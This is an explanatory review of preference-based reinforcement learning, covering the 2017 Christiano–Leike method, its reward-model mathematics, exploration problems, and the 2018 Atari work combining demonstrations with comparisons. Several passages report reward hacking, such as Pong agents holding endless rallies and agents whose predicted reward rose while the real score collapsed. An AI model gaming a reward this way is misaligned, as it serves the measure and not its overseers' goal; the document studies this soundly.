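# Starting from demonstrations: imitation and supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning from preferences

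## Learning from comparisons, and the 2017 agents that began with random play

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two samples of that behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to score well by those predictions. The method is now best known for its part in making chatbots, but it took its modern form in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari video games. Many later systems add an imitation stage, in which the system learns to copy recorded human examples before the comparisons begin. The purpose of that stage is easiest to see in a system trained without it.

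*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as the function an agent uses to make decisions, which gives every available action a probability in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number after each action, called the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over time. Training can only use what the agent has experienced, so the agent must sometimes try actions other than the one that currently looks best. This is called exploration, and its crudest form is to take a random action some fraction of the time. In an Atari game, where the reward is the score, learning doesn't start if random button-pressing never scores, because every button looks equally good.

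A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task, stored as pairs of situation and action. Behavioural cloning uses those pairs as supervised training data and trains the policy to predict the person's action. Zhang and colleagues describe a small drone that learned to follow forest trails from pictures taken by cameras on a hiker, each labelled with the direction in which the hiker walked. Cloning needs no reward and no trial and error, but small mistakes compound. If the drone drifts a little off the trail, its camera captures views unlike those in the training data, so the policy predicts poorly and the drone drifts further. Reward models have a similar problem with situations unlike those in their training data.

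Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, used neither a written reward nor demonstrations. They avoided demonstrations because people can recognise much behaviour that they can't perform, such as the right way to move a robot that has many joints and a body unlike a human's. The featured example was a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), teaching the backflip took about 900 human judgements and less than an hour of the evaluator's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less graceful backflip.

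### Three processes and a pair of clips

The system has two neural networks, the policy and the reward model, and three processes that run in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts. The second takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from that play and sends them to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The third fits the reward model to all the answers collected so far except "can't tell". The policy then trains with the updated reward model, and its new play supplies new clips.

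The query distribution is the distribution of clips that annotators see, and here all the clips come from the policy's own play. The software draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has three separately trained copies of the reward model predict which clip in each pair the annotators will prefer, and sends out the pairs on which the copies disagree most.

Contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds, so an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. In the conference version of the abstract, Christiano and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the agent's interactions received feedback. Once a person has answered a few hundred or a few thousand queries, the reward model can score thousands of hours of play frame by frame, which no person could do.

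The researchers also removed hints about what the agent should do, so that it could learn this only from the comparisons. They blacked out the score display in the Atari games, and they stopped the robot simulations from ending an episode when the robot fell over, since that would reveal that falling is bad.

### From a click to a number

A click says which clip is better and nothing about how much reward any moment in it deserves. To get from one to the other, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for extracting scores from pairwise choices (the Elo ratings of chess players work on the same principle). Let $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ be the reward model's output for the observation and action at step $t$. Add these outputs up over each clip, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

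$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Call this probability $p$; the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 2 is then $1 - p$. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the predictions and the actual answers, which for a single comparison is

$$L = -\bigl( m_1 \ln p + m_2 \ln (1 - p) \bigr)$$

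The pair $(m_1, m_2)$ is (1, 0) if the person chose clip 1, (0, 1) if they chose clip 2, and (½, ½) for a tie. The total loss is the sum of $L$ over all the comparisons collected so far.

Suppose the reward model gives the left clip a total of 1.5 and the right clip 0.5. The exponentials are 4.48 and 1.65, so the predicted chance that the person picks left is 4.48 / 6.13, or 73%. If the person picks left, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31, and training pushes the two totals slightly further apart. If the person picks right, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient on the totals is reversed and about 2.7 times as large. A tie gives a loss of 0.81 and pulls the totals together. A single answer doesn't identify which moment in the clip deserves the credit. The network has to learn that from many comparisons in which moments appear in different combinations.

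The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change any prediction when the clips are the same length. The researchers therefore rescaled the model's output to a fixed mean and spread before training the policy on it.

They also allowed for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This barely changes the prediction in the example (73% becomes 71%), but it matters more when the model is confident. When the totals differ by five, the plain formula gives the lower clip a 0.7% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 5.0 if the person chooses it. With the allowance, the chance is 5.6% and the loss is 2.9, so a single mistaken click has less effect on the model.

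The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of what happens in it. The contractors' instructions likewise told them to consider only events they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. But *SP3O* (2026), taking up an objection that Knox and colleagues raised in 2022, points out that a person may prefer a clip for the position in which it ends. In one of the Atari games, judgements that took account of what might come after the clip seem to have helped the agent.

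### What the untrained policy put on screen

OpenAI's post says that the agent "starts by acting randomly". The first clips anyone judged came from a policy network with random weights. On the robot tasks, this untrained policy supplied the clips for 175 of the 700 comparisons, or a quarter. On Atari, it supplied the clips for 500 comparisons, out of 5,500 in the runs with human annotators.

Annotators could judge only what the agent did. If they wanted a backflip and no clip contained anything like one, they could only prefer the twitch that went in a slightly better direction. An untrained policy mostly behaves badly, so the researchers wrote instructions that helped contractors compare bad behaviour. For the four-legged Ant, contractors were to prefer a robot standing upright or, failing that, the one whose centre was higher. For the pendulum, the researchers warned of "a lot of ties where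 the pendulum has fallen".

Why spend so many labels on it? A policy that trains against a reward model with random weights learns nonsense, and may not recover. On Atari the researchers fitted the reward model to the first comparisons for 200 passes before any reinforcement learning began, to lower the risk of what they called irreversibly learning a bad policy. After that they thinned the labels out. On the robots the labelling rate after $T$ frames was proportional to

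$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T + 2\times10^6}$$

which halves the initial rate by two million frames and cuts it to a tenth by eighteen million. The Atari schedule had the same shape with five million in place of two. Christiano and colleagues describe this "label annealing" as a balance: the reward model has to be decent from the start, and it also has to adapt as the agent gets better and reaches new states. On Atari they trained it on the latest 3,000 labels only, so the clips of random play had dropped out altogether by the time the total reached 3,500.

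In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argued that a random policy covers few states and does nothing coherent, so its clips are monotonous and hard to judge. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, makes the same argument. Lee and colleagues granted that demonstrations would help but said they are notoriously hard to get. They instead let the agent explore before asking anyone to compare clips. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent earns reward only for novelty, measured by the distance between its current state and the nearest states it has already visited. In tests on a four-legged walking robot with 1,400 comparisons, this pretraining made learning faster and the final gait better. It also improved a reimplementation of the 2017 method on two of the three walking and running tasks, which is stronger evidence for pretraining because the rest of that method was unchanged.

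In these tests, a program answered the questions by looking up each clip's true reward, so clips of a flailing robot were no harder for it to judge. The gain must therefore have come from more varied experience and more varied clips. It is plausible that human annotators also find such clips easier to judge, but these tests don't show whether they do.

Recent work still has to deal with this problem. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) pretrains the policy to seek novelty, because nothing guides it until a reward model exists. *UBP2* (2026) instead learns the reward from scratch, without any earlier interactions, and uses the system's uncertainty to direct exploration.

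### Robots, Atari and the cars in Enduro

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well on average as agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers guess that a learned reward helps more along the way because it gives credit to whatever usually comes before success. The human results call for some caution because each comes from a single run, while the other curves average five, and one of the authors judged the clips for two of the tasks.

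Results on Atari were mixed. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games, and on most of them the agents did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of programmed answers. Training on programmed answers came close to true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong, did so slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never did on Space Invaders and Breakout. With human annotators, the Qbert agent failed to clear the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds from that game are hard to follow. One possible reason given in the paper for the gap between human and programmed answers is an uneven query distribution, since contractors worked at uneven rates and their labels could be concentrated in narrow stretches of the agent's experience.

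DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), is more negative than the paper about Breakout and more positive about Enduro. It says the method failed "to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout, but the paper reports Breakout scores of 20, and 50 with enough labels, compared with about 2 for random play. The announcement calls the Enduro result superhuman.

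Enduro shows the exploration problem better than any of the other games. It is a racing game in which the player earns points by overtaking, and random play doesn't overtake. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reproduces the standard reference scores: 0 for random play, 309.6 for a human tester, and 301.8 for DQN, DeepMind's game-playing algorithm of 2015. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari policies with a variant of another algorithm, A3C. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced A3C, reports that it scored −82.5 on Enduro after four days of training, in a test where play begins from positions that human players had reached. That is no better than random play, which scores −81.8 in the same kind of test, according to *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015). DQN scored 475.6 from such starts, so the game was learnable,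 but not with A3C's kind of exploration.

Programmed answers couldn't rescue the agent. When neither clip contains any reward, the program declares a tie, and a tie between two cars that overtake nobody says nothing about how to overtake. People did something more useful. They tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the reward model picked that up and passed it on to the policy as a trail of small rewards leading to the big one. The agent with human labels beat A3C trained on the real score and reached about the level of DQN. (That is hardly superhuman, since DQN itself came in just under the human tester.)

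This is a real success, but the annotators could reward progress only because some clips showed more of it than others. On a task where random play makes no visible progress, every pair is a tie for people as well, and collecting more comparisons will not help.

### When the questions stop early

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed. In the most instructive test, they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model was then frozen, and the policy kept training against it without new comparisons to correct it.

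Performance was poor and sometimes strange. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of strokes. This is reward hacking, behaviour that raises the measured reward without serving the goal behind it. According to the paper, the distribution of states the agent visits shifts during training, so early comparisons capture only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximises that part can behave oddly. Leike and colleagues add that, as the agent keeps exploring, the reward model must estimate rewards for situations on which it has no feedback, and some of those estimates are too high.

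Random play in Pong averages a score of −20.7, where −21 means losing every point. Early clips therefore show many missed balls and almost no winning shots, so they provide plenty of material for learning that missing is bad but very little for learning that scoring is good. This may explain the endless rallies, which avoid misses without scoring.

This problem resembles the compounding errors of behavioural cloning. In both cases, a network learns from one set of situations, and then the agent's own behaviour carries it into another. The 2017 work addressed this by asking questions throughout training, and later work suggests that when the questions are asked matters more than how cleverly they are chosen. Christiano and colleagues had already found that on some tasks, picking the pairs on which the reward models disagreed did worse than picking at random. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) suggested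 in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this happens because the pairs that look most informative often show behaviour the current policy no longer produces, so the answers improve the reward model in situations the agent no longer encounters. Asking only about recent behaviour brought substantial gains, and drawing even a fifth of the questions from the full history made results worse on their walking and running tasks. However, Lee and colleagues did find clever selection useful on their hardest walking task. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain over random choice, and a much larger effect from how much behaviour each question covers.

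Language models have the same problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from one policy's answers and then scores those of a second policy, which moves further from the first with every update. Retraining the reward model as the policy changed, with the old comparisons reweighted to resemble the new policy's answers, improved results on summarisation and chat. Another common response, first used with the language models of 2019, is to penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point.

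Random play in 2017 was both the agent's starting point for finding reward and the source of the first clips that people judged. Replacing it with a policy cloned from demonstrations, as Ibarz and colleagues did on Atari in 2018, changes both, but does not necessarily improve both. In any system, the choice of whether to start from imitation therefore affects what the agent can reach by exploring and which behaviour ends up in the comparisons that train the reward model.

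## Atari in 2018: starting the agent from expert play

Random play was enough to get the 2017 agents started in Pong, but getting started in Montezuma's Revenge is much harder. The player moves through a series of rooms and scores no points until they collect the key in the first one. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps to the key: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, and climb a third ladder. DQN, which explores by taking occasional random actions, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

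In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained the agent on recordings of expert play before asking anyone to compare clips. The team came from DeepMind and OpenAI and included three people who had developed the 2017 method. They hoped demonstrations would make the clips less monotonous than clips from random play, and would make better use of people's time, since comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per hour.

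### Ten right actions in a row

An illustrative calculation shows why imitation helps exploration. The agents choose from 18 joystick actions. Suppose that a reward requires ten particular actions in a row. A policy that picks uniformly at random gets all ten right with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{18}\right)^{10} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-13}$$

or about 3 in 10 trillion. A policy that has learned from demonstrations to pick the right action 90% of the time succeeds with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The random policy needs 3.6 trillion attempts on average, and the imitating policy needs about three.

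Rewards are easier to reach in real games, because many different sequences of actions will get a player down a ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) estimates that random play in that game earns a reward about once every half-million steps. A run of 50 million steps would then include about 100 rewards, which might be enough for an agent that can see the score. But an agent that learns from comparisons benefits only if the rewards appear in the clips. In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the clips covered at most 340,000 steps, under 1% of the agent's play. If they were drawn at random, all the clips together would contain, very roughly, fewer than one of the 100 rewards on average.

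The advantage of imitation shrinks as the sequence of actions gets longer. If the agent picks the right action 90% of the time, its chance of getting 100 in a row right is about 1 in 38,000. Errors in behavioural cloning also compound, because one wrong jump can leave the agent somewhere the expert never went. Imitation makes the nearer rewards reachable, but the agent still has to learn the rest by reinforcement.

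### The training protocol

Ibarz and colleagues set out their protocol as an algorithm, which runs in this order:

1. An expert plays the game and provides the demonstrations.
2. The software pretrains the policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning, for 20,000 batches of data.
3. The policy plays the game, and the software stores this play.
4. The software draws pairs of clips from it, each clip about 1.7 seconds long.
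5. An annotator compares the clips in each pair, and the answers go into an annotation buffer.
6. Optionally, the software adds automatic comparisons that rank clips from the demonstrations above the agent's.
7. The reward model trains on the annotation buffer for 50,000 batches.
8. The software pretrains the policy on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, now with rewards from the reward model.
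9. The main loop begins. The policy plays and trains for 100,000 steps on rewards from the reward model, the annotator compares clips from the new play, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches on all the comparisons so far. The loop runs 500 times.

The policy needs two rounds of pretraining because the policy and the reward model depend on each other. The reward model can't learn until people have compared some clips, and a policy with random weights would produce the monotonous clips that the researchers wanted to avoid. The first round therefore trains the policy to play a little like the expert. The learning algorithm also uses a reward for every step of the demonstrations, but the researchers had withheld the game score, so the untrained reward model supplies small random numbers during this round. According to Ibarz and colleagues, this noise acts as a regulariser, which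 helps keep the network from fitting a small set of demonstrations too closely.

By the second round, the reward model has learned from up to 500 comparisons by the annotator, and in some experiments also from up to 1,000 automatic ones, so its scores for the expert's play are somewhat informative. The policy can now learn roughly how much reward the expert's moves lead to, as well as which moves the expert made.

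### How DQfD uses a demonstration

Ibarz and colleagues trained the policy with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD). Hester, Vecerik and colleagues at DeepMind had developed this method for games with a known score and described it in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). DQfD extends DQN. Its network takes in a situation $s$ and estimates a value $Q(s, a)$ for each action $a$. This value is the total future reward if the agent takes that action and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent takes the action with the highest value, except for a small share of random actions.

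The first part of the training objective, the Q-loss, makes these values consistent from one step to the next. If action $a$ brings reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, its value should equal $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action in $s'$. The loss is the squared difference:

$$J_Q = \bigl( r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*; \theta') - Q(s, a; \theta) \bigr)^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount, 0.99 per step, and $a^*$ is the action to which the network currently assigns the highest value in $s'$. The network's weights are $\theta$, and $\theta'$ is an older copy kept fixed for thousands of steps so that the target doesn't move with every update. DQfD also applies the loss over several steps at once, which carries the value of a reward back to earlier moves more quickly.

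Training with the Q-loss on demonstrations alone produces inaccurate value estimates. The expert took only one action in each situation, so the data don't show the value of the other 17. Some of the estimates for those actions will be too high by chance. Because the Q-loss uses the highest estimated value in the next situation, it selects these overestimates and spreads them to earlier situations.

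Hester and colleagues prevented this with a large-margin loss on the expert's action, $a_E$:

$$J_E = \max_a \bigl[ Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) \bigr] - Q(s, a_E)$$

The margin $l$ is 0 for the expert's action and a fixed positive number for every other action, which Ibarz and colleagues set to 1. Suppose the expert jumped, and the network assigns a value of 2.0 to jumping and 1.5 to walking left, the next-highest action. Adding the margin raises walking left to 2.5, so the loss is 0.5 and training pushes the two values apart. The loss reaches zero once every other action's value is at least 1 below that of jumping, and an agent that picks the highest-valued action then copies the expert.

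The large-margin loss isn't enough alone either. It compares actions within a single situation but doesn't make the values in successive situations agree, so reinforcement learning would have no consistent estimates to improve. DQfD therefore applies both losses to the demonstrations. It also penalizes large weights to limit overfitting.

Like DQN, DQfD keeps past experience in a replay buffer and trains on small samples from it. In Ibarz and colleagues' version, the buffer holds the agent's latest million steps and keeps the demonstrations permanently. A priority bonus increases how often the demonstrations are sampled. The large-margin loss also continues to apply to them throughout training, so the policy keeps imitating the expert long after pretraining.

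Ibarz and colleagues made one change to suit a learned reward. The current reward model scores each sample as it is drawn from the buffer, which stores no rewards. Improvements to the reward model therefore apply immediately to old experience and demonstrations.

Hester and colleagues had already shown that combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning can work far better than either alone. With the real score available, DQfD averaged 4,638 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 576 for pure imitation and 0.1 for a strong version of DQN without demonstrations.

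### Results on nine games

Ibarz and colleagues kept six games from the 2017 experiments and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore. Their demonstrations came from an expert game tester, who had recorded three to nine episodes of each game for the earlier DQfD work. The recordings were short, from about 12 minutes of Breakout to 84 minutes of Qbert.

Every agent trained for 50 million steps, equivalent to almost 39 days of continuous play. The researchers tried four amounts of feedback, from 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons. They assumed a person could make 750 comparisons an hour, so the largest amount would take about nine hours. In most runs, though, a program made the comparisons using the game's true reward.

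The table shows approximate scores with 6,800 programmed comparisons. The agents in the third column also had the automatic comparisons from step 6. The fourth column gives the scores of ordinary DQfD agents, which trained on the game's own score.

| Game | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | DQfD with the game score | Demonstrator's average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
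| Breakout | 100 | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | no gain from more comparisons | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, however many comparisons they received. In Hero, extra comparisons helped only when the agent also had demonstrations. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations and the fewest comparisons outscored agents with six times as many comparisons but no demonstrations.

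Using only 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and using half worked about as well as using the full set. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

The demonstrations made no significant difference in BeamRider, Breakout and Pong, and they hurt performance in Enduro. The Enduro demonstrator averaged only 641 points, which the trained agents beat in every condition, so the large-margin loss kept pulling the policy towards lower-scoring play. Demonstrations also hurt in Enduro when the agent learns from the real score. Hester and colleagues report 1,930 for DQfD and 2,200 for the agent without demonstrations.

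Enduro also shows that an agent could overcome poor exploration without demonstrations. The 2017 agent, which used A3C, scored 0 there with programmed comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues replaced A3C with a form of DQN, and their agent scored 1,600 without any expert play.

Ibarz and colleagues report in their abstract that the full method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, but in their results section they report eight, all except Private Eye. In the discussion, they give the figure of seven for runs with about 1,000 comparisons, so the two counts may refer to different amounts of feedback. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously damaged the imitated policy unless the software also added the automatic ones.

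The abstract also claims "strictly superhuman performance on 2 games", Pong and Enduro. In Pong, the human standard was a demonstrator who averaged −8 and whose best result was a draw. The agent scored 19 out of a maximum of 21, but agents without demonstrations also scored 19, so the result can't be credited to expert play. The Enduro result is more convincing because the agent's 1,200 also exceeds the 860 that *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) lists for an average human player.

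An average player is still a low standard for calling an agent "superhuman". *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) compares the usual human baseline with world records. On a scale where random play is 0% and the baseline is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%.

### How far the agent got in Montezuma's Revenge

Ibarz and colleagues say that demonstrations allowed the agent to learn exploration-heavy games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's 3,000 points are a real gain over no progress at all, but they don't show that demonstrations solved exploration in that game. The score is only 9% of the demonstrator's average and is below the 4,753 points that Pohlen and colleagues give for an average human.

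Most of the shortfall must come from how DQfD learns and explores rather than from the learned reward. Even when trained on the game's real score, DQfD reached only 4,640 points, about 28,600 behind the expert.

Other methods published in 2018 achieved much better results with demonstrations when they used the real score. Pohlen and colleagues scored 29,384 points with five demonstration episodes, using an algorithm that could plan about ten times further ahead and 128 copies of the agent playing in parallel. Salimans and Chen scored 74,500 with one demonstration, without imitating it. They started the agent near the end of the recorded game, where it needed only a few correct actions to match the demonstrator's remaining score, and moved the starting point earlier as it succeeded.

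In a simple test problem, starting from recorded states cut the learning time from exponential in the number of required actions to quadratic. The method requires a simulator that can restart from any recorded state, and training took two weeks on 128 GPUs. The trained agent was also brittle, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time during evaluation. Still, a demonstration could clearly help more with exploration than it had in DQfD.

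In Hero, by contrast, the agent fell short mostly because it had to learn the reward from comparisons. It scored 35,000, about half of the demonstrator's 71,023. DQfD with the real score reached 106,000 and beat the demonstrator's best game, so the demonstrations and the algorithm were good enough. Ibarz and colleagues point out that ordinary DQfD has an advantage, since it receives the true reward at every step while their agent gets feedback on less than 1% of its experience.

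Seaquest shows what a learned reward can miss. The agent controls a submarine that has to surface, but it never learned to do so. The researchers had hidden the end of each game from the agent and substituted a small penalty, and the agent gained more than it lost by staying down and using the extra time to shoot.

In Qbert, exploration isn't much of a problem when the game supplies the score. Hester and colleagues report scores of about 20,700 without demonstrations and 21,800 with them. But demonstrations helped a great deal when the reward came from comparisons. They may have helped mainly by giving the annotator better behaviour to judge, rather than by leading the agent to rewards it couldn't have found alone.

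The 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge also depended on comparisons generated by a program. Agents trained on human annotators' comparisons did clearly worse. The annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, much as the Enduro annotators had rewarded progress towards overtaking in 2017, but here this preference trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. They also penalised deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. Annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons, which further hurt performance in this game but had little effect in most others.

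Imitation was fragile. Ibarz and colleagues discovered this by accident when they blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the images the agent saw. The agent's scores fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. The expert's moves were still in the buffer, but the network had learned them from images that differed slightly from the agent's.

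### When the imitation loss fades out

The agent keeps learning from the demonstrations during reinforcement learning, through a large-margin loss. Ibarz and colleagues also tested a version closer to imitation followed by reinforcement learning, in which they pretrained the policy as usual and then gradually phased out this loss during the main loop. Enduro scores rose, as they had hoped, because the agent was free to depart from a mediocre driver's example. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, however, performance fell as the loss faded.

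A good start was therefore not enough in the games where it mattered most. The demonstrations probably also stayed in the replay buffer and kept contributing to the Q-loss. If so, the agent had more help than a good start alone, and the test understates how inadequate a good start is by itself.

Hester and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using the real score. In the hardest games, their agent drew on the demonstrations more often as training went on. They suggest that expert data becomes more useful when the agent reaches new screens. The start of a demonstration helps an agent find the first key, but the later part helps only once the agent can get that far. A method that only filled the replay buffer with demonstrations at the start, and let new experience replace them, did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

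Pohlen and colleagues dropped pretraining altogether. Instead, a quarter of every training batch came from expert demonstrations throughout training. Removing the demonstrations severely hurt performance in games with rare rewards, while removing only the imitation loss made little difference. The agent could learn from the rewards recorded in the demonstrations without having to discover them itself, so it didn't need to start by imitating the expert.

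Whether to keep using demonstrations is still an open question. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, describe training on demonstrations first and preferences second as the standard approach, but warn that the second stage can lose information found only in the demonstrations. They instead train the reward model on both together, and treat the demonstrations as better than the agent's current behavior throughout training. This beat a two-stage baseline on all four of their simulated tasks. The result supports their warning but doesn't directly test the 2018 method, because the baseline learned a reward from the demonstrations instead of cloning a policy, and all the feedback was synthetic.

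*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) reports evidence that agents can do without the old data. It attributes much of the forgetting to the sudden change from old data to the agent's own experience, which disrupts the value estimates. After a short warm-up phase that collects data to bridge the two, the agent can discard all the old data and still learn faster than agents that keep it. However, these agents began with reinforcement learning on large, varied datasets, which give a network far more to learn from than five expert games of Montezuma's Revenge.

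## Atari in 2018: which clips the reward model learned from

Demonstrations gave the Atari agent a better starting point and changed the play that annotators judged. An agent that explores at random, guided only by comparisons, visits a narrow range of situations. Its clips look alike, so an annotator's comparison gives the agent little information. Ibarz and colleagues list this problem first among those they describe with learning from comparisons.

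### From the cloned policy to the improving agent

In a run with the full amount of feedback, the first 500 pairs of clips came from the cloned policy, before any reinforcement learning. The other 6,300 came from the agent as it improved. After every 100,000 steps of play, the software picked 25-step clips at random from those steps and paired them up. The number of new pairs fell during training, on roughly the same schedule as in 2017, which works out to about 50 per 100,000 steps at the start and 5 at the end. Half of the 6,300 came in the first quarter of training.

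Unlike the 2017 Atari system, the 2018 system kept all its old comparisons, so clips from the cloned policy still made up about 7% of the comparisons at the end. Human annotators labeled clips in batches about every six hours, so their answers could lag up to 1.2 million steps behind the agent's play.

Ibarz and colleagues also dropped the 2017 practice of asking people to compare the pairs of clips on which copies of the reward model disagreed most, because it did no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates. Randomly chosen clips show the agent's behaviours in proportion to how often they occur, so something the agent does 1% of the time fills about 1% of the footage.

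### How many pairs have a winner

An illustrative calculation shows why this matters when rewards are rare. Suppose a program compares 500 random pairs by their game score, and each clip has a probability $p$ of containing any reward. A pair can have a winner only if at least one of its clips contains reward, which happens with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^2$$

If 0.1% of clips contain reward, that is 0.2% of pairs, or about 1 in the whole batch of 500. If 10% of clips do, it is 19%, or about 95 pairs. (A few of those would still be ties, because both clips might earn the same reward.)

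The 0.1% is an invented figure, and it is too high for random play in Montezuma's Revenge. Salimans and Chen estimate one reward per half-million steps, which would put a reward in roughly one clip in 20,000. A batch of 500 pairs would then have about a 5% chance of including even one clip with a reward.

The reward model can learn little from a batch of ties, as its training loss shows. The loss on a tie is at least ln 2, or 0.693, however good the model is. A model that has learned nothing and gives every clip the same score also has a loss of 0.693 on every pair, tied or not. If 95 of 500 pairs have a winner, a perfect model could lower the average loss to about 0.56. If only one pair has a winner, the perfect model could lower it only to 0.692, almost the same as the loss of the model that has learned nothing.

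Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of "indifferent" answers in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are sparse. The reward models for both games ended up close to the lowest possible loss, but this is weak evidence of learning because an untrained model would start close to it too. The paper doesn't compare the share of indifferent answers with and without demonstrations, so it is unclear how much cloning reduced them.

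Even when one clip wins, the comparison doesn't show by how much. A reward of 10 against 11 produces the same answer as 10 against 100. The model can learn this difference only from other pairs that connect those amounts, such as 11 against 100. In Seaquest, the comparisons did not convey how much more collecting divers and bringing them to the surface was worth than shooting enemies.

### Comparisons with the expert's clips

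Some runs used the demonstrations to produce extra comparisons without more human labeling. The software paired each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the expert's clip as the winner, which added 1,000 comparisons.

These automatic comparisons improved scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They made no significant difference in most other games and lowered scores in Breakout. High scores in Breakout depend on tunnelling through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces behind it. The demonstrator never did this, so the automatic comparisons favoured mediocre play.

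The rule often gives a different result from the game score. If the expert walks across a room without scoring and the agent stands still without scoring, they tie on game score, but the automatic comparison still favours the expert. The reward model therefore learns partly to recognise expert play, whether or not it earns points. Ibarz and colleagues note that this resembles generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the network mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. Rewarding the agent for acting like the expert is useful when it is nowhere near the first reward in the game.

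The researchers also tried asking for comparisons between two clips from the demonstrations, so that the reward model would cover more of the game, but performance didn't change. This counts against the simplest coverage explanation, that the reward model only needs clips from more places. Both methods included the rooms the expert reached, but only the automatic comparisons compared the expert's play with the agent's. Perhaps the reward model needed that contrast. Two expert clips both show good play, so comparing them gives no information about the agent's mistakes.

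This isn't settled, though, because the pairing wasn't the only difference. The automatic comparisons also supplied a winner where the score would have given a tie. The paper describes the failed idea in just two sentences of an appendix and gives no scores for it.

### A finished reward model and a new agent

Could a reward model from a successful run train another agent by itself? Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game with 6,800 comparisons, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch on its scores. (Each human experiment ran only once, so choosing a best run implies that these models had learned from programmed answers.)

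The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than an agent that had trained alongside its reward model. It should have had an easier time, since its rewards were informative from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

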